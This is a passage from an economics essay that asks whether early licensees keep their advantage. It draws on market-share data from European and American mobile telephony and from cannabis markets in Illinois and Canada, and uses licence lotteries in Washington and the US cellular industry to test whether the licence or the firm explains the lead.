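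The European data of Gomez and colleagues, on 65 companies in 19 countries from 1998 to 2008, show a decline that came earlier and then stopped. The average pioneer had 50% of its market in 1999, 41% in 2005 and still 41% in 2008. The average later entrant had 24% in both 1999 and 2008. These are averages per firm, and some countries had two pioneers.

Profit margins converged more. In 1999 they averaged 37% for pioneers and 4% for later entrants, many of which were still building their networks. In 2008 the averages were 39% and 28%. Here too the gap stopped closing, staying at 9 to 11 percentage points from 2005 on. Later entrants therefore became profitable without lowering pioneers' average margin.

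Part of the remaining difference in profit may come from the kind of customer each firm had. According to Bijwaard and colleagues, the businesses that made the most calls mostly signed up with the incumbent or a very early entrant, while ordinary consumers joined in large numbers only towards the end of the 1990s. Two firms with the same number of customers could therefore have very different revenues.

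Gomez and colleagues also estimated how third-generation (3G) networks affected the pioneers' lead. In their model, a pioneer gains 1.39 percentage points more market share each period than a later entrant in the same situation. About 93% of a firm's share carries over to the next period, so these gains accumulate. The lead stops growing when the 7.1% of it lost each period equals the 1.39 points gained, which gives a lead of 1.39 ÷ 0.071, or about 20 points. This is close to the gap in the raw data.

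The pioneer's extra gain in market share falls once a country has a 3G network. The paper reports a gain of 1.27 points, but this includes a small benefit from 3G that later entrants also got. The coefficients imply a gain of about 0.94 points relative to later entrants, and the lead would then level off at about 13 points instead of 20. The extra gain in profit margin drops from 4.44 points to 1.58. Margins carry over less from one period to the next than market share does, and the long-run lead in margin falls from about 16 points to 6.

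These totals are rough. If the carry-over rate for market share were 90% rather than 93%, the initial lead would be 14 points instead of 20. The 3G effect on share is only weakly significant (at the 10% level), though the evidence for an effect on profit is stronger. The average gaps hardly moved after 2005, although one would expect them to have kept narrowing, since all 19 countries had a 3G network by 2006. The effect may take longer to show, or mergers among later entrants may hide it.

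Jakopin and Klein (2012), in *First-mover and incumbency advantages in mobile telecommunications*, used the widest sample, 191 operators in 49 countries. They too found that early entry had a stronger and longer-lasting effect on market share than on operating margin. They explain that later entrants partly made up for their small size by keeping costs down, for example by selling tariffs without a handset, outsourcing work and finding other ways to distribute their products.

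They also found that an operator's place in the order of entry predicted its success somewhat better than the time since the pioneer's launch. This counts slightly against the idea that a first-round licence is valuable because of the length of the head start, though less so if months are a poor measure of a head start, as the penetration results suggest.

### Early licence or old monopoly?

Licensing prevents firms from picking their own date of entry, which removes one kind of selection, but it doesn't make the dates random. A government that saw its old monopoly becoming too powerful might bring the next round forward, and one that wanted to protect the monopoly before privatising it might delay the round. In both cases the date depends on how strong the first-round holder is. Firms also decided whether to apply, and a good company might not want a fourth licence in a country where most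 people already had phones.

Entry could also affect penetration, since a new competitor may lower prices and bring in new users. Bijwaard and colleagues tested for this by replacing each country's growth in phone ownership with the average growth in other countries that had reached the same level. The results differed in the first three months after entry but were similar afterward, and a formal test found no significant problem at any point. But with so few entrants, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

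The later entrants may not have been weaker firms. The typical later entrant in one European country was an incumbent in another, so it had money and experience, though it lacked the old monopoly's well-known name.

Jakopin and Klein examined these two advantages separately in 49 countries. Being the pioneer was only loosely related to being the former monopoly, and each was associated with better results, so the pioneers' success wasn't just due to some of them being former monopolies.

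Eggers, Grajek and Kretschmer (2012), in *Performance Implications of Core and Complementary Pre-Entry Experience*, studied 90 operators in 30 countries from late 1998 to mid-2004. They estimated how many subscribers each operator had and how much each subscriber called, allowing for prices, national income and the size of rival networks. They then compared firms with different histories.

Firms that had previously run fixed-line or analogue mobile networks in the country attracted more subscribers to their digital (second-generation) networks. In the long run the difference was 6.2% of the population, which is large given that the average operator served 16.8%. When the two kinds of experience were considered separately, analogue mobile experience made no difference and the benefit came from the fixed-line business. It was clearly larger for firms that used the same brand for fixed-line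 and mobile services.

This is fairly strong evidence that part of the pioneers' lead came from the old monopoly and not from an early mobile licence. Analogue operators were the first mobile licensees in many countries. They had a head start of many years, but analogue phones never reached many people, so these operators had few customers to carry over.

Early entrants into digital service attracted customers who called more, but only if the firms had already run a digital network in another country. Those firms' customers talked for about 133 minutes more a month, where the average across all operators was 173 minutes. The firms also had fewer customers, by 2.6% of the population. Eggers and colleagues think these firms had learned which customers were worth pursuing and arrived in time to sign them up. Firms with the same experience that entered later did not attract customers who called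 more.

How governments chose the firms also mattered. Early entrants had customers who used their phones more if the firms had won their licences in an auction or a comparison of business plans, but not if the government had handed them out without a contest. A contest presumably picks abler firms, so the difference looks like selection, which the timing of licences cannot rule out. The main result for experienced early entrants held after controlling for the method of award.

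Greece is the most useful single case, because it is the only country in Bijwaard and colleagues' data where the former fixed-line monopoly was not the first into mobile. Two private operators, listed in the data as Vodafone and TIM, started together in July 1993. The monopoly's subsidiary, Cosmote, came later, but it grew far faster than any other entrant they studied. If timing were all that mattered, Cosmote should have ended up with a small share. The case fits the findings on brands, but one country isn't enough to separate the effect of Cosmote's name from that of good marketing, which other researchers have credited.

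### The American telephone companies' head start

The United States licensed two operators in each market in its first round but gave one of them an easier path. The FCC had at first planned a single system per market, but it eventually divided 40 megahertz of spectrum equally between a local telephone company and a firm from outside the telephone business. More operators would have left each with too little spectrum. AT&T estimated that cutting each system's spectrum from the 64 megahertz planned in 1970 to 20 would raise the cost of serving each user from about $650 to about $1,600, according to Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*.

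A telephone company could apply only in places where it already ran the local lines. The court in *MobileTel, Inc. v. F.C.C.* explained that this rule was meant to leave only one eligible telephone company in nearly every market and so avoid delay. Where several did apply, they usually settled among themselves.

The commission received 194 applications for the other half of the spectrum in the 30 largest markets, 396 in the next 30 and 567 in the 30 after that. Up to eight firms competed for a single licence, according to Gregson's *Cellular licenses*, and the hearings to choose between them often took more than a year. Lawsuits delayed some markets well into the 1990s. The commission later turned to lotteries for the smaller markets.

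Commercial service began in Chicago on 13 October 1983, under Ameritech, a telephone company. The telephone company launched first in most markets, but not in all. In Washington and Baltimore, the rival had already run an experimental system and launched in December 1983, four months before Bell Atlantic. In Indianapolis, the rival launched three months ahead of the telephone company.

No study seems to have measured whether the telephone companies' head start still affected market shares years later, so the evidence is indirect. The European results suggest that the effect was small, because hardly anybody had a mobile phone. The American industry did not reach a million subscribers until October 1987, four years after the Chicago launch, when well under 1% of Americans were customers. A rival that started two years late could still compete for nearly the entire market.

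Changes in ownership soon confused the comparison as well. In 1985 PacTel, a telephone company, bought the media company Metromedia's rival licence in San Francisco. Many similar purchases followed, which Davis describes as blurring the distinction that regulators had spent so long creating. By then a telephone company could own the late licence in one city and the early one in another.

The telephone companies had a second advantage, which came from their telephone business and would have existed even if both operators had launched on the same day. Their rivals needed them to connect mobile calls to the ordinary telephone network, and complained that the connections they got were poor. Reiffen, Schumann and Ward (2000), in *Discriminatory Dealing with Downstream Competitors*, tested the complaint by comparing local markets. Where ownership of the lines to customers was more concentrated,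 cellular output and quality were higher, which suggests that telephone companies ran mobile networks efficiently. Where ownership of the facilities that connect networks was more concentrated, output and quality were lower, which suggests that telephone companies also discriminated against rivals.

The two cellular operators together had a more important head start over the firms licensed in the next round, for personal communications services (PCS), a newer kind of mobile service. In *Concerns About Competition in the Cellular Telephone Service Industry* (1992), GAO, Congress's investigative agency, advised the commission to give first preference for the new licences to firms that were not already selling cellular service in the same market. GAO also warned that delay would let cellular carriers introduce the advanced services themselves, using spectrum they already had.

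The cellular operators kept most of the market for the first few years. In September 1998 their trade association asked the commission to drop its cap on how much spectrum one company could hold in a market. *FCC keeps spectrum cap for urban markets* (RCR Wireless) reported that the commission kept the cap in urban markets partly because cellular carriers still held more than 80% of the national wireless market. That figure came from another trade group, which wanted to keep the cap, although two commissioners said it had convinced them.

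That lead is weak evidence of entrenchment, because the new operators were still building networks, and the European entrants took more than three years to reach a stable share. Mobile phones had also spread much further than in the 1980s, with 50 million American subscribers by 1997, almost a fifth of the population. The cellular pair therefore had a long head start and a large lead in customers, whereas the telephone companies' earlier lead over their rivals was short and had gained them few customers.

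### Which pioneers still led in 2008

The country figures that Gomez and colleagues collected end in 2008. Operators have since built two more generations of networks and many have merged, so the figures can't show who leads today. For most of these countries, they do show where pioneers stood a decade or more after the first competitor arrived. Outcomes varied widely around the averages.

| Country | Pioneer's share, 2001 | Later entrant's share, 2001 | Pioneer's share, 2008 | Later entrant's share, 2008 |
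| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland | 70% | 15% | 62% | 19% |
| Germany | 40% | 10% | 36% | 14% |
| Spain | 56% | 22% | 45% | 27% |
| Belgium | 55% | 22% | 45% | 28% |
| Britain | 28% | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| Greece | 32% | 37% | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is an average per firm. Germany and Greece had two pioneers each, so the two German firms together still held 72% of their market in 2008. The Swiss pioneer had almost twice the one-third share that an equal split among three firms would have given it, and at the pace of 2001 to 2008 it would have needed decades to fall to that level. In Spain and Belgium, the pioneer's lead over the average later entrant shrank much faster, roughly halving in seven years.

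By 2001 Britain's pioneer was barely ahead of its competitors. The British row seems to count only one of the two firms that launched in January 1985 as the pioneer. One likely reason for the small lead is the timing of the later licences. The fourth operator entered within two years of the first digital service, before most people had chosen a network, whereas most European countries left a much longer gap. The two 1985 firms had a head start of several years, but they had built only a small customer base with analogue phones. Britain's fifth operator arrived when nearly everyone had a phone, and it was still very small a few years later.

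A pioneer can also recover its share through mergers. The Dutch pioneer's share fell from 52% in 1999 to 39% in 2003, was 40% in 2005, and then rose to 50% in 2006. The average later entrant's share also grew, from 16% in 2005 to 25% in 2008. Both could rise only because mergers had reduced the number of firms, which undid part of what the later licensing rounds had achieved.

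## Do first licensees keep their market share? Cannabis in Illinois and Canada

European mobile customers had contracts and phone numbers that tied them to the first network they joined. Legal cannabis buyers can change brands at their next purchase, so newcomers should find it easier to win customers from early growers. Illinois and Canada both licensed growers for medical patients first and opened the adult market later. In Illinois, the medical growers still collect most of the revenue six years after adult sales began, but in Canada, the two companies that led at the start lost more than half their combined share in a little over two years.

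### Illinois: a head start of about three years

Illinois licensed 21 cultivation centres for its medical programme in 2015, according to the state Department of Financial and Professional Regulation's *2025 Annual Cannabis Report* (2025). When adult-use sales began on 1 January 2020, those centres were the only legal suppliers. The state has not licensed another cultivation centre, but the 2019 law that legalised adult use created smaller licences for newcomers, mainly craft growers, who grow cannabis on a limited area, and infusers, who make edibles and similar products.

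Parabola Center's *How Illinois Marijuana Rules Built A Marketplace Controlled By A Few* (2026) puts the incumbents' head start at roughly two years. That is about right if the head start ended when the state awarded the first craft licences in 2021, but the new licensees still had to raise money and build. *Illinois Cannabis Testing Data* (2026), the dashboard behind the HHI of 831 mentioned earlier, uses the state's records of compulsory laboratory tests. It shows that no craft grower had any flower tested until March 2023, so the cultivation centres had the adult market for flower to themselves for more than three years.

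### How much the incumbents kept

The Parabola Center campaigns for small cannabis businesses, so its figures need checking. It used 16 quarters of shop sales from 2022 to 2025, collected by the data company Headset. Its researchers traced every active brand to the company that controls it, and assigned the brand to the smaller company when ownership was unclear.

In the last quarter of 2025, 17 incumbents, which hold 20 of the 21 cultivation-centre licences, took almost 79% of revenue, according to a study covered in Illinois News Joint's *The Illusion of Competition reports on Illinois cannabis market concentration*. The study also found that between early 2022 and late 2025, brands from other states grew from 1.3% to 11.9% of revenue, and independent Illinois firms from 0.2% to 8.1%. These figures imply that the incumbents had about 98% in early 2022 and lost roughly a fifth of their share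 in under four years.

The incumbents probably lost less market share as manufacturers than as brands. Most of the out-of-state brands entered by paying an Illinois producer to make their products, and the incumbents own most of the production capacity. An incumbent may therefore earn money from making a product whose sales count toward a rival's share.

Concentration also fell for most of the period. Up to mid-2025, the HHI, calculated by owner, was lower than a year earlier in all ten quarters for which the data allow a comparison. It rose in the third quarter of 2025. The four largest companies' share of the market grew from 45% at the low point to 47% a year later, and the number of companies behind the brands fell from 91 to 79 during 2025. The two-point rise is small, and the Parabola Center itself attributes some of this to an ordinary shakeout after oversupply. It is too early to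 say that the decline in concentration has ended.

State records mostly agree with the Parabola study. The study reports that 21 of 89 craft licences are operating, and IDFPR counted 21 of 87 in September 2025. In the laboratory records, cultivation centres account for 88.1% of the packages of flower tested in 2025 and craft growers for 11.8%. The gap between this 88% and the study's 79% is about what one would expect, because the laboratory records count by grower and the study counts by brand owner. The laboratory records also cover only flower, and they count packages, which may differ in size.

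The study's comparison of items sold with revenue looks doubtful. According to the study, independent firms sold 27% of all items in late 2025 but took only 8.1% of revenue, while companies operating in several states sold 42% of items and took 69% of revenue. The monthly totals in IDFPR's *Adult Use Cannabis Sales Figures Released for January* (2026) work out to about $25 per item for that quarter, so the average independent item would have sold for about $7 and the average multi-state item for about $40. Yet the study describes independents as confined to flower, which is not normally that cheap. They may sell many single joints, or Headset may count items differently for different products. The revenue shares seem more reliable.

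In the laboratory records, the cultivation centres' share of tests dipped to 80% in the third quarter of 2025, mostly because laboratories tested less of their flower rather than more from craft growers. Craft growers have never had more than about 680 packages tested in a quarter, so the total for that quarter can't have been much above 3,400, compared with an average of about 5,600 over the whole record. The cultivation centres' share recovered to 84% in the next quarter.

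### The terms of the later licences

A cultivation centre may have up to 210,000 square feet of canopy (the area under flowering plants), while a craft grower started with 5,000. The 2019 law let the state's agriculture department raise the craft growers' limit in steps of 3,000 to a maximum of 14,000, but the department did not open applications for increases until March 2024. Growers who wanted the extra space had to operate for a time, then get their building plans approved and pay for construction.

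The small canopy also made it harder to raise money, because much of the cost of a site does not depend on its size. Scott Redman, who runs the craft growers' association, told legislators that the offices, vaults and transport bay are the same for 5,000 square feet as for 14,000. If these cost $2 million, that is $400 per square foot at 5,000 square feet, $143 at 14,000, and less than $10 for a full-sized cultivation centre. A state-commissioned study found that 5,000 square feet did not earn enough to attract investors (WTTW News, *Illinois Celebrates Dispensary Openings While Manufacturers Face Significant Challenges*, 2024). Banks were already wary because cannabis is illegal under federal law. Reese Xavier, who won a craft licence in 2021, had still not raised enough to build three years later, even with a state loan.

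If being early gave the incumbents an advantage beyond their larger licences, craft growers should sell less than their share of the permitted canopy.

| Craft growers counted | Canopy allowed to each | Craft share of all permitted canopy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 21 operating | 5,000 sq ft | 2% |
| The 21 operating | 14,000 sq ft | 6% |
| All 87 licensed | 5,000 sq ft | 9% |
| All 87 licensed | 14,000 sq ft | 22% |

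Craft growers accounted for 11.8% of tested flower in 2025, about twice the largest share of canopy that the 21 operating firms could have had. The craft growers that opened therefore did better than their licences would predict, though the exact ratio means little because some incumbents may have left part of their canopy empty and craft packages may be smaller. There is no sign that customers or shops held back the craft growers that were already open.

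Craft growers' flower was also about as good as that of the incumbent cultivation centres. It passed 96.9% of its safety tests, compared with 95.7% for the centres' flower, and potency was similar. The centres' true pass rate is probably a little lower, because two of their largest sites show almost no failures, which *Illinois Cannabis Testing Data* attributes to missing records. Better growing therefore doesn't explain the incumbents' lead, although easier access to money may.

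The other important restriction is on extraction, which turns raw cannabis into the concentrate used in vaporisers and edibles. Illinois has no licence for extraction alone. Cultivation centres and craft growers may extract, but many craft growers told the state's consultants that they were unlikely to sell concentrate because they had so little canopy. Infusers may not extract, so they mostly buy concentrate from cultivation centres that sell competing products. Many infusers complained that prices were far above the market rate and that they needed an existing relationship to get a fair deal. In September 2025, only 16 of the 55 licensed infusers were operating.

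The restriction matters more as flower gets cheaper. The Parabola Center reports that wholesale flower prices have fallen by nearly 40% since 2022. Incumbents can make up for this with their margins on concentrates and vaporisers, products that most independents can't make themselves.

### Who wanted these terms

The incumbents clearly benefited from the limits, but the evidence that they obtained them is thin. South Side Weekly (2024) reports that many of the large companies lobby through a trade group, the Cannabis Business Association of Illinois, for limited canopy for craft growers and against letting people grow cannabis at home. It cites no lobbying records or testimony. It also reports that Ben Kovler, the chief executive of Green Thumb Industries, one of the largest incumbents, has publicly described limited licensing as a "moat" around companies like his. This shows that he understood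 the advantage, which is less than Carpenter and Moss would require as proof of capture. (Growers, or investors who hoped to become growers, also paid for ballot measures in Ohio and Florida, which a later section covers.)

Governor J.B. Pritzker gave a different reason for limiting the number of licences, saying in 2021 that too many cannabis shops would leave new owners from disadvantaged groups unable to make money. This is a reasonable argument for capping the number of shops, but it doesn't explain why a craft grower's licence covers only 5,000 square feet, 1/42 of the space allowed to a cultivation centre. That limit would make sense if lawmakers expected people with little capital to be able to afford the smaller licence, but it was too expensive for them.

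A bill in May 2023 would have raised the craft canopy limit to 14,000 square feet, according to Illinois News Joint's *Illinois Senate creates cannabis omnibus*, but bills of this kind failed for several years, partly because of a dispute with the hemp industry. Bills in 2024 that would have made cultivators set aside concentrate for infusers also stalled. In June 2026 the governor signed a law that sets the craft canopy limit at 14,000 square feet. It had passed the House 77 to 31 and the Senate 47 to 10, as Illinois News Joint's *Gov. Pritzker signs cannabis omnibus bill into law* reports. The law also waives some fees for small firms, adds powers against anti-competitive practices and creates a lottery for infuser licences.

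If the incumbents resisted the larger canopy, they delayed it for about three years but could not prevent it. The change is smaller than it sounds because growers could already apply for 14,000 square feet. The published list of the law's provisions does not include an extraction licence. Even if all 87 craft growers built to the new limit, they would have about 22% of the permitted canopy.

### Licences and revenue in the shops

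Dispensaries provide a useful comparison because canopy limits don't apply to them. The *Illinois Adult Use Cannabis Industry Disparity Study* (2024), by Nerevu Group, a consulting firm hired by the state, examined whether the new industry discriminated by race or sex. It found that firms owned by women or minorities had 59% of adult-use dispensary licences, compared with 21% in the medical market. According to the Parabola Center, the same study found that these firms earned only 12.5% of dispensary revenue.

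The large gap between 59% and 12.5% is weak evidence of entrenchment. The study covered sales from January 2020 to January 2023. The existing medical dispensaries sold to adults throughout, but the first dispensaries licensed under the state's social equity programme, which favours applicants from areas or families harmed by drug enforcement, did not open until November 2022. A firm that had a licence but no shop still counts fully towards the 59%, though it adds nothing to the revenue. Johnson (2024), the state's cannabis regulation oversight officer, warned in a letter introducing the study that it was difficult to draw conclusions from such limited sales data.

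The figures for the following year suggest a much faster change. During 2023, social equity businesses increased their share of adult-use dispensary sales from 0.1% to 11.9%, according to the Cannabis Regulation Oversight Office's summary of the findings of its *Disparity Study*. These businesses are a different group from the firms in the 12.5% figure, though many firms belong to both. New retailers thus gained about as large a share of sales in one year as craft growers had of tested flower almost three years after their first test. By mid-2025, social equity dispensaries outnumbered older ones.

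Ownership of the new shops and farms also changed. In the three years to June 2025, the state approved 62 transfers of dispensary licences, 37 of craft-grower licences and four of cultivation-centre licences. Only 87 craft-grower licences existed. Some may have changed hands more than once, but many of the winners have evidently sold their licence or brought in a new owner. Resale also complicates the evidence from Washington State's lottery for cannabis licences, which the next section covers.

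In 2023, Illinois had only 118 active cannabis brands, the fewest of any state Headset compared, and ten of them made 68% of sales (Capitol Fax, 2023). Prices were among the highest in the country but have since dropped. MJBizDaily's *Illinois cannabis retailers sold record amount of product in 2025* (2026) reports that shops sold 52.1 million items, up from 49 million, while revenue fell from $1.7 billion to $1.5 billion. Part of the fall in revenue may come from a new tracking system, because some of the earlier sales figures used prices before discounts.

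### Canada: the early leaders lose half their share

Canada legalised adult sales in October 2018, and companies that had grown cannabis for medical patients supplied the new market. The investment bank Canaccord Genuity estimated that two of the largest, Canopy Growth and Aurora Cannabis, together had almost 50% of sales volume in the first three months. It thought that the top four, which also included Tilray and Aphria, could have more than 70% (Lamers 2019, *Largest marijuana firms already control most of Canada’s regulated adult-use market*).

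Within just over two years, the same four companies had about 38%. The figures below come from the data firm Hifyre and the investment bank ATB Capital Markets, as reported in MJBizDaily's *Aurora Cannabis leads Canada in market share decline while smaller companies gain* (2021).

| Company | First quarter of 2020 | First quarter of 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Canopy | 15.5% | 11.6% |
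| Organigram | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| Tilray | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Redecan | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Village Farms | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Hexo | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| Auxly | 2.1% | 3.1% |

Aphria had the largest market share in early 2021, at 14.9%. Canopy disputed the trend and put its own share at 15.7% in the last quarter of 2020, but that is still well below half of the share it and Aurora initially held together. Aurora kept only about 40% of its share over a single year, while European mobile operators kept about 93% of theirs from one period to the next.

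The new leaders lost share too. MJBizDaily's *Tilray's share of Canadian cannabis market plummets, but Auxly shines, data shows* (2021) covers four provinces. Hexo had the largest share there in October 2021, at almost 13%, down from 17% in January. That total includes Redecan, which Hexo had bought that summer. Tilray, which had merged with Aphria in May, had fallen from almost 20% to about 12%. Auxly had doubled its share to about 10% and passed Canopy, and Organigram was back up to about 7%. Raj Grover, who runs a chain of cannabis shops, said that small producers with better products were taking the sales. Many of these companies have merged or restructured since October 2021, so the figures can't show who leads now.

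Much of the market share that Canopy and Aurora lost in Canada went to other early licensees rather than later entrants. Hexo, Redecan, Organigram and Aphria had also grown cannabis for medical patients before 2018, so the share of all the medical growers together must have fallen by less than that of Canopy and Aurora. The 79% in Illinois is the share of a whole class of early licensees. No comparable figure seems to exist for Canada, so part of the difference between the two markets comes from how share is counted.

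Canada's sales also remained concentrated. Ten companies made 66% of all legal sales between October 2019 and December 2021, while about 200 others shared about a third, according to government figures in MJBizDaily's *Fewer than 10% of Canadian cannabis licensees exited market, government report shows* (2022). An early licence did not guarantee a place among the ten, but being large evidently helped.

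### Why the results differ

Canada and Illinois differed most clearly in the number and terms of their later licences. Four months after adult sales began, Canada had more than 100 licensed companies and another 840 applications in progress. By October 2022 there were 920 active licences, and companies with a standard licence faced no canopy limit. A newcomer could therefore grow as large as Canopy if it could find the money and customers, whereas Illinois law forbade newcomers from growing that large. Illinois incumbents also competed only with growers in their own state, because moving cannabis across state lines is illegal.

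Canada also shows how newcomers with small licences fare in an otherwise open market. Since 2018 it has offered a micro licence, limited to 200 square metres (about 2,150 square feet) of canopy. Micro licensees held 38% of all licences by mid-2022 but made only 0.3% of sales between October 2019 and December 2021. This is partly because many were licensed late, as the number of micro licences rose from 20 at the start of 2020 to 340 in July 2022. But even the 178 micro growers in the production figures could together plant less canopy than two Illinois cultivation centres. The results in Illinois and Canada fit the design view, in which licensees' market shares follow the size of their licences.

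Overbuilding is the usual explanation for the decline of the Canadian leaders, and producers certainly grew far too much cannabis. In late 2021, licence holders had 1.4 billion grams in storage, and producers had destroyed about 900 million grams since 2018. Legal sales in the last quarter of 2021 were about C$1.3 billion, equal to 230 million grams of dried cannabis at the average price of C$5.66 a gram. At that rate, the stock would have lasted a year and a half. It would actually have lasted longer, because much of the revenue came from other products.

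However, growers other than the early leaders also overbuilt. The ten largest growers produced 43% of the dried cannabis, and 307 other standard licence holders produced 56%. Industry-wide overproduction would lower prices for everyone, but wouldn't by itself move market share from Aurora to Hexo.

Having a lot of money early probably did more damage. Aurora lost C$3.3 billion in its 2020 financial year, and Canopy lost about C$2.3 billion in calendar 2020. Companies that had expanded before anyone knew what customers would buy later had to cut back. David Kideckel, the ATB analyst who wrote the report on market shares, said Aurora's new managers were concentrating on more profitable premium products instead of defending its share of cheaper ones, so some of its decline was deliberate. The losses also include accounting charges, and the published totals don't show how much the companies wasted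 on unneeded greenhouses. Still, an early licence can lead a firm to invest too much too soon. Later entrants could build for a market they could already observe, as the fading view would predict.

Prices fell in both Illinois and Canada, so falling prices alone can't explain the difference. They hurt the companies that depended most on dried flower. In Canada, edibles, vaporisers and other new products became legal about a year after flower, and Auxly credited its growth to its success with these products. An Illinois newcomer with the same plan would have had to get its concentrate from an incumbent.

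Capital was scarce for newcomers in Illinois. The state lent about $20 million to 33 craft growers, infusers and transporters in 2023, but a year later only 40% of the growers and infusers that had received loans were operating. This was partly because of the small canopy, so lack of money was not an entirely separate cause. Cultivation centres had also had years of income from medical sales to pay for their buildings. New York and Minnesota tried to reduce this disadvantage for newcomers, and a later section covers how well that worked.

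Owning shops may also have helped early firms keep their market share. Many Illinois incumbents own dispensaries as well as farms, so a new shop may have to buy its stock from a competitor. Companies that both grow and sell cannabis cut the share of their output that went to independent shops from 86% to 72% between mid-2019 and March 2020, according to a trade publication cited by South Side Weekly. But they nearly quadrupled production over the same period, so if sales kept pace, independent shops received about three times as much as before. In most of Canada, a provincial agency buys from growers and supplies the shops, which makes it harder for an early grower to control what they stock. Those agencies also collect a markup, and MJBizDaily found that governments owned the country's most profitable cannabis businesses.

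## Is it the licence or the firm? Evidence from licence lotteries

The mobile and cannabis figures leave some doubt about how much the firms' own strengths mattered. The old telephone monopolies had money and familiar brands before they had mobile licences, and the Illinois cultivation centres already had years of income from medical cannabis. Lotteries are the best evidence on this because, if a government draws licensees at random from a pool of applicants, winners and losers should be equally able on average. Any lasting difference between them must then come from the licence.

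But a lottery removes only the regulator's choice. Firms still decide whether and how often to apply. A firm that enters ten draws is more likely to win a licence than a firm that enters one, and it probably has more money, so researchers need to compare firms that had the same chance of winning. Winners can also drop out later. In Minnesota's cannabis lottery of June 2025, the 249 winners still had to pass a criminal background check, find a site with local approval and submit a business plan, according to CRB Monitor News (2025). If weak firms fail at that stage, the firms that open are no longer a random group.

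### Washington's cannabis shops

Washington State began legal cannabis sales in July 2014 and at first allowed 334 shops, the number of liquor stores the state had once run. Cannabiz Media's *Marijuana License Lottery* reports more than 2,000 applications. The fee was only $250, but applicants also had to secure a site at least 1,000 feet from schools and parks, and many landlords didn't want a cannabis shop. The Washington State Liquor and Cannabis Board's *Post-Cannabis-Retail-Lottery FAQs* list 75 local areas that needed a lottery and 47 that did not. Seattle had 191 applications for 21 licences.

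Hollenbeck and Giroldo (2021), in *Winning Big*, used these draws to test whether a shop does better when its owner has others. Firms could apply more than once but could own no more than three shops. Of the 97 firms that applied three times and won at least once, 76 got one shop, 18 got two and 3 got three. Since they had all applied the same number of times, chance decided which of them would own more than one.

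The state records every cannabis sale, so the data cover about 80 million transactions up to September 2017 and include both wholesale and retail prices. Profit here means sales minus wholesale costs, before deducting rent and wages. The estimates below are for April 2016 to April 2017.

| Comparison of shops | Extra monthly profit per shop in a chain |
| --- | --- |
| No adjustment | $29,000 |
| Owners made the same number of applications | $22,500 |
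| Also in the same city and month, and of the same age | $31,700 |
| Also corrected for winners that never opened | $35,000 |
| Corrected, shops open for a year or less | $16,100 |
| Corrected, shops open for more than a year | $45,800 |

Allowing for the number of applications reduces the gap by a little over a fifth, so some of it seems to reflect the kind of firm that applies often. Comparing shops in the same city raises the gap again, to about $380,000 a year, which is large given that the average shop made just under $1.2 million. To correct for winners that never opened, Hollenbeck and Giroldo relied on the number of licences each firm had won, which was a matter of luck, instead of the number of shops it opened. Eleven firms did not use their licences, and the state blocked another seven, partly over their locations.

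The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The corrected estimate is consistent with an effect anywhere from under $10,000 to over $60,000 a month. An estimate in proportional terms implies that belonging to a chain roughly doubled a shop's profit, while the dollar figures suggest an increase of a quarter to a third. The first-year gap of $16,100 could easily be due to chance.

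Chain shops had higher revenue than single shops while charging less for the same products. Their average revenue in 2017 was $2.75 million, compared with $2.03 million for single shops, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Small Enterprises Benefit from Economies of Scale in Marijuana Retailing*. They also paid lower wholesale prices, stocked more brands and had thinner margins. Chains and single shops did not differ in price or range at first, but the gaps grew over time. Hollenbeck and Giroldo think a chain can spread the fixed cost of dealing with suppliers over several shops, which lets it stock more, and that a wide range attracts customers who care about price.

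This is good evidence that the terms of a licence can matter for years, whoever holds it. Two similar applicants ended up with quite different businesses because one of them won a second shop. The result fits the design view, and the Illinois craft growers were in a similar position because they had to spread the cost of a vault over a small canopy. It also counts against keeping every licensee small to protect competition, since customers paid less at the chains. But these chains had only two or three shops, so the study can't show what a company with fifty would charge.

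It also can't show what an early licence is worth, because chains and single shops opened at about the same time. The advantage came from holding more licences.

### The American cellular lotteries

The FCC held lotteries for cellular licences because hearings to compare the applicants for more than 1,400 licences, two in each of 734 areas, would have overwhelmed it. There was also a political reason, according to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum*. The commission would have preferred auctions, but broadcasters, who had free licences, did not want a sale to suggest that the value of licences belonged to the Treasury. Congress authorised lotteries for non-broadcast licences in the early 1980s. The FCC held hearings for the 30 largest markets and lotteries for the rest.

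The commission received nearly 400,000 applications, according to *Moving Toward a Market for Spectrum* (1993) by Kwerel and Williams, two of its staff members. Shelves at the processing centre broke under the load. Even spread across every cellular licence in the country, that would be about 270 applications for each. Applying cost nothing until 1987 and $230 by 1993, and companies known as application mills sold standard applications at a modest price. New America's *The Art of Spectrum Lobbying* (2007) describes dentists, lawyers and accountants forming partnerships to enter draws for hundreds of licences.

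Applicants had good reason to enter. Hazlett gives a rough value of $10 billion for the 858 rural licences in 1990, or about $12 million each, so a one-in-500 chance of winning one was worth about $23,000. People will keep applying as long as an application costs less than the chance is worth. If *n* applicants each spend *c* on a licence worth *V*, entry stops being profitable when *V*/*n* = *c*. By then the applicants have together spent *n* × *c* = *V*, the whole value of the licence.

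Economists call spending money to obtain a valuable privilege, instead of producing something, rent-seeking. Hazlett and the economist Robert Michaels wrote a 1993 paper on its cost in the cellular lotteries. Kwerel and Williams point out that a fee or an auction payment only moves money to the government, whereas the time lawyers spend on applications is lost. Cheap standard forms probably kept the total far below the value of the licences. If each application used up $1,000 of time and money, 400,000 of them would have cost $400 million.

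Resale added another cost, because lottery winners were seldom telephone operators and a licence generally had to change hands before anybody could get service. Operators who wanted networks that worked across regions then had to buy licences one at a time from hundreds of holders. Hazlett cites a 1992 commission estimate that assembling two national networks, Cellular One and Mobile Link, had probably cost more than $1 billion in brokers' fees alone.

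The lotteries were still quicker than hearings. The commission later reported average times from application to award of 720 days with hearings, 412 with lotteries and 233 with auctions, according to RCR Wireless's *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. But the last draw came more than six years after the decision to use lotteries.

### Keeping the money and losing the market

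A partnership of dentists that won a cellular licence in the first round and sold it for several million dollars did very well. Ten years later the partnership had no share of the mobile market, though the licence's new owner might still have led the local market.

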